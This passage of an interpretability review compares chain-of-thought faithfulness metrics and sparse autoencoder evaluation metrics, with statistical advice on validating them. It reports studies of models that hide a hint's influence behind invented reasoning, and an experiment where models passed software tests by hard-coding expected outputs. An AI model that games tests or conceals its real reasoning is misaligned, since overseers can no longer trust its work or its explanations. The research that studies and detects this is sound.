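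Training on one of these four metrics improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons across three models, two datasets and two training methods. If training moved the other scores at random, about 72 would improve. The comparisons overlap and many of the gains are tiny, so 96 is modest evidence of a shared property. Training on the added-mistakes metric worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because the added-mistakes test rewards sensitivity to changes in the text and the paraphrasing test rewards stability.

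Training on the unlearning test carried over to other tests more consistently. It improved scores on the corruption tests and CC-SHAP in 47 of 55 cases, while training on a corruption test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend the unlearning test as the more general training target.

This does not show that it is the more valid test. Sun and colleagues found that most of the gains shared by several corruption tests came from reasoning that supported the chosen answer more consistently. Before training, for example, one model picked the right option after arguing against it. Corrupting reasoning that clearly supports an answer removes more of that support, so several scores can rise together. A clearer argument can still be a false account of how the model reached its answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement between the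 metrics, not their validity.

### Two models with an assumed order

Deciding which test is right requires a criterion independent of the tests. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for one by comparing two models. They divide faithfulness into three properties. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if the question adds no information about the answer beyond what the reasoning gives, and necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

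They measure necessity in two ways. With P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer, the measures are

KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

Grad-Nec = Σ_C g / Σ_all g

KL-Nec is the distance between the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the reasoning. Grad-Nec measures how sensitive the answer is to each token and gives the reasoning tokens' share of the total sensitivity. Both should be higher for more faithful reasoning.

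Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B difficult science questions with hints, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen and 54.3% for DeepSeek, so Jia and colleagues took Qwen to be more faithful. Grad-Nec was higher for Qwen, as expected. KL-Nec also separated the models clearly, but was higher for DeepSeek.

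Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is unreliable on its own. But acknowledging a hint and needing the written reasoning are different properties, and in the hint test a model can have one without the other. Suppose one model writes "the user suggests B, so I will choose B". Its confidence in B is 0.95 with this reasoning and 0.90 without it, because the hint is still in the prompt. Another model invents a derivation of B and never mentions the hint. Its confidence is 0.95 with the derivation and 0.60 without it. If all other answers count as one alternative, KL-Nec is 0.02 for the model that mentions the hint and 0.33 for the one that hides it. KL-Nec would then rank the models correctly on necessity but in the wrong order on disclosure.

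The assumed order is also less certain than a 35-point gap suggests. In Young's study, Qwen3.5-27B led OLMo-3.1-32B by 27.0 points on one classifier and trailed it by 12.7 on another, so changing the classifier shifted the gap by almost 40 points. Using four judges to answer the same question partly guards against the quirks of any one judge, but all four may interpret "acknowledgement" the same way.

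Even if the order is right, a single pair of models is a weak test, because a metric unrelated to faithfulness would rank two models correctly half the time. Scoring many examples from each model doesn't change that. Grad-Nec could also favour whichever model writes longer reasoning, because it adds up sensitivity over all the reasoning tokens. If every token had equal sensitivity and the prompt were 200 tokens long, Grad-Nec would be 0.80 for 800 tokens of reasoning and 0.90 for 1,800, ignoring the answer's own tokens. Comparing traces of similar length would test for this.

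Jia and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence for the gradient measures because they compare versions of the same model. In one, models learned to pass visible software tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. Three altered training methods made the models mention this trick much more often in their reasoning, while ordinary training and a fourth method did not. The same three methods reduced the share of sensitivity that fell on the prompt. This supports a link between the gradient measures and disclosure, although length could still contribute.

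### Human labels and constructed cases

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used human labels as the criterion. They tested a standard step-removal score, which deletes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer. A larger change is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. These are the average scores, grouped by the human labels:

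| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.230 | 0.405 |
| Wrong answer | 0.371 | 0.397 |

The score was higher for the unfaithful reasoning in both rows, and its AUC for identifying faithful reasoning was 0.349 overall. Noise alone would move the AUC towards 0.5, so a value well below 0.5 points to a systematic error. Almost all of the reversal within these groups came from correct answers, where the AUC was 0.333, compared with 0.470 for wrong answers.

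The pen problem suggests why. A model that solved the problem itself can solve it again after a researcher deletes a step, so its answer barely changes, whereas one that built an argument around a given answer may change its answer when part of that argument is deleted. Angdembay and colleagues therefore interpret the score as measuring how tightly the answer and the text are coupled.

Human labels have weaknesses too. Annotators read the text without seeing the model's computation, which is why *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) warns that their judgements may be unsound. Annotators may also have been influenced by whether the answer was right, since wrongness alone predicted the "unfaithful" label with an AUC of 0.696. A language model that read the reasoning predicted the label better, with an AUC of 0.782, but it uses much the same method as the annotators, so Campbell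 and Fiske's warning about shared methods applies.

Angdembay and colleagues also built a test that needs no annotators. They collected problems that a model got wrong, added a hint towards the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They counted these traces as unfaithful and compared them with reasoning from problems the model had solved unaided. The step-removal score again tended to rate the unfaithful traces as more faithful, with an AUC of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

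This is only partly independent confirmation. A model can usually solve a problem again if it has already solved it without help, so Angdembay and colleagues expected low scores for the faithful group. The labels are also noisy. When the researchers reran Llama without the hint, it solved 59% of the problems it had supposedly needed the hint for.

Other researchers have built cases where the true reasoning is better known. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes tasks that Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) designed so that the outputs reveal which intermediate steps a model must have computed. Angdembay and colleagues report that some tests that alter the reasoning scored below chance on these tasks too.

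Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava (2025) edited models to produce matched pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning. *CASE* cites their study as evidence that filler tokens and early answering are among the most reliable tests, while Angdembay and colleagues cite it as evidence that prominent tests often fail to beat random baselines. Both descriptions can be accurate if most of the tests did badly.

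### A family of constructs or a set of bad measures

Young concludes that faithfulness is a family of related constructs, and Sun and colleagues reach a similar view. A good argument for separating at least two of these constructs, disclosure and dependence, needs no experiment. A model that openly follows a hint discloses its reason, but it can reach the same answer without writing that reason down. A model that invents a derivation can depend on the text to reach its answer while hiding the real reason. No single score could rank these two models correctly on both properties.

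This view can excuse any metric, because whenever a test fails, its defenders can say that it measures some other kind of faithfulness. Renaming the step-removal score as a measure of coupling is reasonable because it implies that the score should be low whenever a model can solve the problem again without the text. Researchers can test that by comparing easy and hard problems. But the score is still unsuitable for its original use, finding invented justifications for correct answers, because it tends to pick out the genuine reasoning instead.

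Campbell and Fiske's approach would test the family view properly. Researchers could measure dependence with step removal and unlearning. They could measure disclosure by asking people whether the text gives the hint as a reason, and by testing whether a reader can predict from the reasoning how the answer will change without the hint. If the family view is right, the two measures of disclosure should agree with each other more than with either measure of dependence.

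Current results fit this pattern only in part. Scores on the unlearning test and the corruption tests tend to improve together, as two measures of dependence should. But Young's classifiers barely agree about sycophancy hints, although all of them are supposed to detect acknowledgement. Dhaini and colleagues' two metrics agree hardly more than they would by chance, although one contains a near copy of the other. Faithfulness probably covers several properties, but disagreements this large also suggest that some tests are poor measures of the property they are meant to measure.

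## How to decide which metric to trust

When two metrics disagree, a researcher needs to know whether either score supports the claim being made. Eight checks cover the causes of disagreement described so far, from noise to faulty metrics. They are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, and a failure at an early check often makes the later ones unnecessary.

### Eight checks

1. State the claim and the construct. "This SAE is better organised" could mean almost anything, so almost any score could seem to support it. "Ablating 20 latents removes gender from a profession classifier without making it worse at professions" is specific enough to fail. Leave out any metric that measures a different property, however good it is.

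2. Work out which parts of the SAE the metric depends on. Sparse probing ignores the decoder, so it can support a claim about detecting concepts but not one about removing or steering them.

3. Match everything except the difference under test. Dictionary size and the number of active latents both affect scores, and so do details that papers rarely mention. In their main experiments, on a one-layer language model, Baker and Li switched six one-line implementation details separately, such as the initial scale of the decoder. Each switch moved at least one measure by more than seven times its typical spread between training seeds. If something remains unmatched, the metric may be fine, but its score can't show which difference caused the gap.

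4. Compare the gap with the noise, both from rerunning the metric and from retraining the SAEs. A permutation test does this by shuffling the scores between the two groups and counting how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. With n training runs of each SAE, its smallest possible p-value is 2 / C(2n, n), where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n runs out of 2n. Three runs of each give 2/20, or 0.10, so they can't reach the 5% level however large the gap is. Four runs give 2/70, or about 0.03. If the gap is within the noise, the metric can't rank this pair, but that doesn't make the two SAEs equal.

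5. Score objects whose order is known, such as an SAE and a damaged copy. If a metric can't detect the damage, don't use it for claims that depend on the damaged part. A pass shows only that the metric detects severe faults.

6. Use artificial data with known features where the metric allows it, with the same settings as in the real comparison. A failure here is a good reason for doubt, though the artificial tasks may be at fault. Autointerp and RAVEL can't take this test, which is not the same as passing it.

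7. Vary the settings that nobody has a reason to prefer, such as the number of ablated latents, the dataset or the probe's batch size. If the ranking reverses, the result holds only for the setting that produced it.

8. Test the intended use, and include the simplest method that could do the job. If an SAE with a better score does no better at the task, the metric is a poor guide for choosing SAEs for that task, whatever else it measures.

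Researchers should choose the metrics and settings before they see any scores, because with eight checks it is easy to find a reason to dismiss an unwelcome result. Baker and Li preregistered their main comparisons and labelled the tests they designed later as exploratory.

### The checks applied to the variational SAE

In Baker and Li's case, the claim is that the variational method organises concepts better than ordinary training. The variational method scores better by 0.082 on SCR, but worse by 0.085 on TPP.

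The claim is ambiguous under the first check, because "organises" could mean separating gender from profession, which SCR tests, or separating one profession from another, which TPP tests. The second check doesn't favour either metric, since both use the encoder and the decoder.

The third check rules out a verdict on the method, because Baker and Li matched the number of live latents but trained only the baseline with the auxiliary loss. A more basic problem is that the variational SAE's variance was fixed, so its encoder never added noise during training. Baker and Li had expected random noise to make the dictionary favour more general concepts by blurring the distinctions between nearly identical latents. They show that with fixed variance, the training objective is the same as that of an ordinary TopK SAE with a penalty on the squared size of its latents. When they matched the implementation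 details on the one-layer model, they found no difference between the two. So even if the variational SAE had scored better on both SCR and TPP, the result would not have been evidence about the effect of noise.

Baker and Li did turn the noise on in other SAEs, again on the one-layer model. At the lowest noise level their code allowed, the SAE explained 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 90% for the TopK baseline. At a higher noise level, two passes over the same word selected mostly different latents. Both results count against the method, and neither depends on SCR or TPP.

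Both margins are larger than the noise from resampling the test texts, but each SAE comes from a single training run. At the numbers of latents that Baker and Li ablated, TPP does better on the known-order check, which uses real checkpoints, but SCR does better on the known-truth check, which uses artificial data. Both metrics also behave differently when the number of ablated latents changes, so there isn't enough evidence to trust one metric over the other.

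Even the better SCR score is poor on the last check. A score of 0.102 means that ablation recovered about a tenth of the accuracy the biased classifier had lost. Deleting gendered words from the biographies recovers most of that accuracy without an SAE.

The results support only two narrow claims about this pair of checkpoints. Ablating gender latents repaired profession classifiers more in the variational SAE, and ablating a profession's latents was more selective in the size-matched baseline. Baker and Li likewise say their comparison describes these two checkpoints, not variational SAEs in general. Judging the method would require noise during training, the same auxiliary loss for both SAEs, and at least four training runs of each.

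### Four policies for a doubtful metric

Researchers who agree on all of these checks can still disagree about what to do with a metric that does badly on some of them.

Karvonen and colleagues prefer to report many metrics, because a single score would hide trade-offs such as the one Matryoshka SAEs make between reconstruction and disentanglement. But a long list of metrics also makes it easy to find favourable results. Suppose a new design is no better than the old one, and each of eight metrics favours one or the other at random. The new design would still win on at least five of them 36% of the time. Lopsided results like this are even more common if the metrics share a method.

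Chanin, who helped write SAEBench's absorption metric, would drop SCR and TPP. Researchers build on whichever design won the last comparison, so a misleading metric can misdirect years of incremental work. Chanin accepts that passing the audit doesn't prove a metric is correct on real language models. The main objection to dropping metrics is that doing so loses information. SCR, for example, can detect a shuffled decoder.

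A third policy is to split the construct into its components and measure each one separately, as *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends for AI benchmarks. TPP is easy to split because it already consists of a targeted effect and a spillover. But, as with faithfulness, researchers can use a split to explain away any failure, so they should have to derive a prediction from it and test that. If SCR and TPP disagree because they test different separations, a second measure of the separation between professions should agree with TPP. If it agrees with SCR instead, the split doesn't explain the disagreement.

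The last policy is to judge SAEs by practical use. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs help people understand models, they should improve performance on "a real, hard-to-fake" task. Such a test avoids arguments about what disentanglement means, and an SAE's failure at the task is visible even when a metric is bad.

Chanin's policy is the safest basis for the main claim of a paper that introduces a new SAE design. The doubtful scores can go in an appendix with their settings. Someone choosing an SAE for a particular job should give the most weight to its performance on that job, although practical tests also have weaknesses, as studies of probing and steering show.

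### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help people train better probes. For each of 113 datasets, they took five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to a small neural network, chose the one that did best on validation data, and measured its AUC on separate test data. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. This design prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs, picking the one with the best test score, and reporting that score as an improvement.

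With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall benefit when training examples were scarce. When some training labels were wrong, or the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, ordinary logistic regression did better on average than an SAE probe.

The choice of baseline made a large difference. In 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, taking each latent's highest value across the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues first compared probes that used only the last token, and SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. That figure rose to 19.6% when they let the SAE probes use the whole text. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text, so without this last comparison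 they would have reported a much larger benefit.

One result was more favourable to SAEs. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a panel of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. A single SAE latent was about as accurate as logistic regression overall, but considerably more accurate on the sentences the panel considered mislabelled. Average accuracy didn't show this difference. Logistic regression could also reveal that the dataset had errors, though, so an SAE wasn't necessary to find them.

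Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Researchers had promoted many of these designs based on their proxy metrics, so this is weak evidence that improving the proxies also improved probing.

Kantamneni and colleagues concede that probing is only a proxy for usefulness. Even a perfect list of the model's concepts might improve probes only a little, because an ordinary probe can already learn the right direction from labelled data. The failure of SAE probes is therefore good evidence against using SAEs for probing, but much weaker evidence that their latents are wrong.

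### Steering against prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. They took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

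score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero on any rating gives a final score of zero. A model that repeats "baseball" endlessly therefore gets no credit for including the concept. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
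| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Across the nine methods that Wu and colleagues tested on both detection and steering, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.33, so how well a method detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers. The linear probe was almost the best at detection and the worst at steering. Prompting, which means asking a language model whether the concept is present or instructing it to include the concept, was by far the best at steering.

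The last two rows show the same thing within a single SAE. Choosing the latent that best separated labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The improvement in detection suggests that the SAEs often had a suitable latent but its description was wrong. AxBench therefore tests the published descriptions as well as the SAEs, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The detection task may also be easy, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

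In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried better descriptions of the latents. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". They gave each latent the tag that best matched its activity and kept at most the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from each site. With tags from several of the sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes relatively little compute, had in AxBench, where it averaged roughly 0.6. Latents had averaged 0.165 in AxBench. The new scores were still lower than those for prompting.

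This comparison gives the SAEs an advantage. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the new SAE scores come from simple topics that Jørgensen and Hansen selected because a latent matched them well. Prompting scores also rose on these topics, which suggests that the topics were easier. A fair comparison would train LoRA on the same topics. The better evidence for the SAEs is that, with the new labels, they included the requested concept almost as reliably as prompting did, whereas with the old labels they were far behind.

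Jørgensen and Hansen also chose latents partly by a score that predicts steering ability. Dropping that score made little difference, so latents selected only for when they fire could still steer well. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where better detection didn't improve steering. The results may differ because a tag such as "baseball" describes a topic that a latent can both detect and promote, while many of AxBench's descriptions concern individual words. Neither study tested this explanation.

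Practical tests can conflict just as proxy metrics do, and for some of the same reasons. Labels, baselines and the choice of concepts changed how useful the SAEs appeared, so a practical test needs the same checks on matching and settings as any other metric.

### Why averaging doesn't settle a conflict

The average of two conflicting scores depends on how the researcher puts them on a common scale. Here are three ways to combine Baker and Li's results. The second assumes that TPP can't realistically exceed 0.42, as in the earlier example.

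| Method | SCR | TPP | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the margins | +0.082 | −0.085 | Almost a tie |
| Divide each margin by the highest realistic score, then average | +0.08 | −0.20 | Baseline ahead |
| Divide the variational SAE's score by the baseline's, then take the geometric mean | 5.1 | 0.55 | Variational SAE ahead, at 1.7 |

All three methods are defensible, but each gives a different result. The choice of scale determines which SAE ranks higher, even though it has nothing to do with which one separates concepts better.

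Averaging scores helps when their errors are independent. In the invented example from the start of the report, 20% of the variation in each score came from the property, 70% from the method and 10% from noise, so a single score had a correlation of 0.45 with the true property. Averaging ten scores that share a method raises this only to √(20/91), or 0.47, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share, while averaging two scores from unrelated methods raises it to √(20/60), or 0.58. SCR and TPP share most of their method, so they are poor candidates for averaging.

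Combining p-values instead of scores doesn't help either. Fisher's combined test, a standard way to do this, multiplies the p-values. For two tests, with q as the product, the combined p-value is

p = q × (1 − ln q)

Suppose SCR gives a one-sided p-value of 0.005 for "the variational SAE is better", and TPP gives 0.995 for the same claim. Their product q is about 0.005, which gives a combined p-value of 0.03, so the variational SAE is significantly better. For the opposite claim, the two p-values swap places and the combined p-value is again 0.03. By Fisher's test, then, each SAE is significantly better than the other. This happens because the test is designed to detect whether at least one of several effects exists, so one small p-value can outweigh a large one.

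Fisher's test also assumes that the p-values are independent. If three tests always gave the same p-value, a researcher who accepted a 10% risk of a false positive would actually run a 17% risk. With five such tests, the risk would be 20%.

Baker and Li argue against combining metrics, citing figures from *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Huang and colleagues built a system in which AI agents test a hypothesis through a series of small experiments. To measure false positives, they shuffled the data so that no real effect remained. At a nominal rate of 10%, Fisher's test gave false positives in 17%, 26% and 31% of cases on three benchmarks.

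These rates don't apply to SCR and TPP, because they come from AI agents that tested claims in fields such as biology and sociology. Dependence between tests probably doesn't fully explain the rates. The benchmark with the 31% rate allowed at most three tests per hypothesis, and three identical tests would produce a rate of only 17%. Irrelevant or badly executed experiments may account for some of the difference.

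Huang and colleagues' own method of combining evidence doesn't require the tests to be independent, and it kept the false positive rate between 8% and 10%. When they stopped screening out experiments that had little to do with the hypothesis, the rate rose to between 13% and 34%. So even a sound method of combining evidence can fail if the individual tests don't bear on the claim, and it is unclear whether SCR and TPP do.

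### What carries over from AI benchmarks

Researchers who test language models for abilities such as reasoning have a similar problem. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended phenomenon, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

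Most of Bean and colleagues' advice applies directly to interpretability. They recommend controlling for unrelated skills that affect a score, such as the ability to follow a strict answer format. For SAE metrics, the equivalent factors are dictionary size and probe quality. Their advice to draw a representative sample of test items is harder to follow because nobody has a list of a model's concepts to sample from, whereas a medical benchmark can sample from the questions doctors face.

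*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a study from September 2026, adapts Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models differently. Capability benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as closely as those for the same concept. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. One widely reported test of social bias produced rankings closer to those from the reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

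The study treats weak agreement with caution, since two benchmarks for "reasoning" may disagree because one is bad or because each uses a different but reasonable definition. No benchmark has been validated well enough to serve as the standard, so the study compares each one with a group of others. SAE researchers could do the same, since SAEBench includes more than 200 trained SAEs, far more than the panels of four for which Chanin computed correlations. They would also need to use the study's statistical methods, which treat related models as a group rather than as independent cases. SAEs of the same design are related in a similar way, and SAEBench has only seven designs, so the results would be less certain than the number of SAEs suggests.

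High correlations between scores for different properties are also weaker evidence of a measurement problem in language models than in SAEs. Freiesleben points out that a leading theory of human intelligence predicts that reasoning and memory scores will correlate, because both depend partly on a general ability. The same could be true of language models, so similar rankings on reasoning and knowledge tests don't prove that the tests are faulty. There is less reason to expect a general factor in SAEs, because improving reconstruction can make disentanglement worse. If every SAE metric agreed, a shared method would be a more likely explanation.

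Freiesleben's main advice is to write down the network of expected relations before designing a test. Psychologists can base theirs on decades of research, but interpretability has no comparable theory. Most of Chanin's five requirements for a metric (that it be repeatable, consistent and able to tell objects apart) would apply to a metric for almost anything. They don't cover how disentanglement should relate to other properties. A more specific network might predict that better-disentangled SAEs have less feature absorption and more selective steering, but not necessarily better reconstruction. A metric whose results contradicted several of these predictions would be suspect even if it were perfectly repeatable.

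Interpretability researchers can test a metric on SAEs whose correct ranking they already know, which they can create by shuffling an SAE's decoder or building an SAE from known features. Researchers who measure AI capabilities often have no better evidence than correlations between benchmarks, because it is much harder to build a language model with a known amount of reasoning ability.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

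In *Position*, a 2026 paper, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu argue that a good score on an interpretability metric such as faithfulness establishes a causal claim only if certain assumptions hold, and that interpretability papers rarely state them. They ask researchers to say whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

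A researcher reporting a high SCR score might disclose a causal claim, that this SAE has isolated the model's own concept of gender, and a strategy, ablation. The researcher would also list three assumptions: the SAE's latents match units the model uses, the ablated latents carry all of the gender information, and the change in the probe's accuracy reflects gender rather than a badly placed threshold. Refitting the threshold could test the last assumption. If the first assumption fails, the researcher can claim only that ablating these latents makes this probe depend less on gender.

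The first assumption is doubtful. Lin and Liu cite work by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE had no equivalent in a smaller one trained on the same data. If the latents change with the SAE's size, at least one of the two SAEs does not contain a complete list of the model's own units.

Lin and Liu have limited evidence of how widespread the problem is. They chose the ten papers they examined themselves. None had a section on such assumptions, and eight relied at least partly on a validation metric instead. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not normally appear. The two coders agreed only weakly about whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions (κ = 0.26).

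The recommendation doesn't depend on those counts, because a causal claim relies on its assumptions whether or not most papers state them. But a list of assumptions could easily become a formality, like a standard paragraph on limitations, so the requirement to test at least one assumption is the most valuable of the five. For a disputed metric, the tested assumption should be the one whose failure would reverse the ranking.
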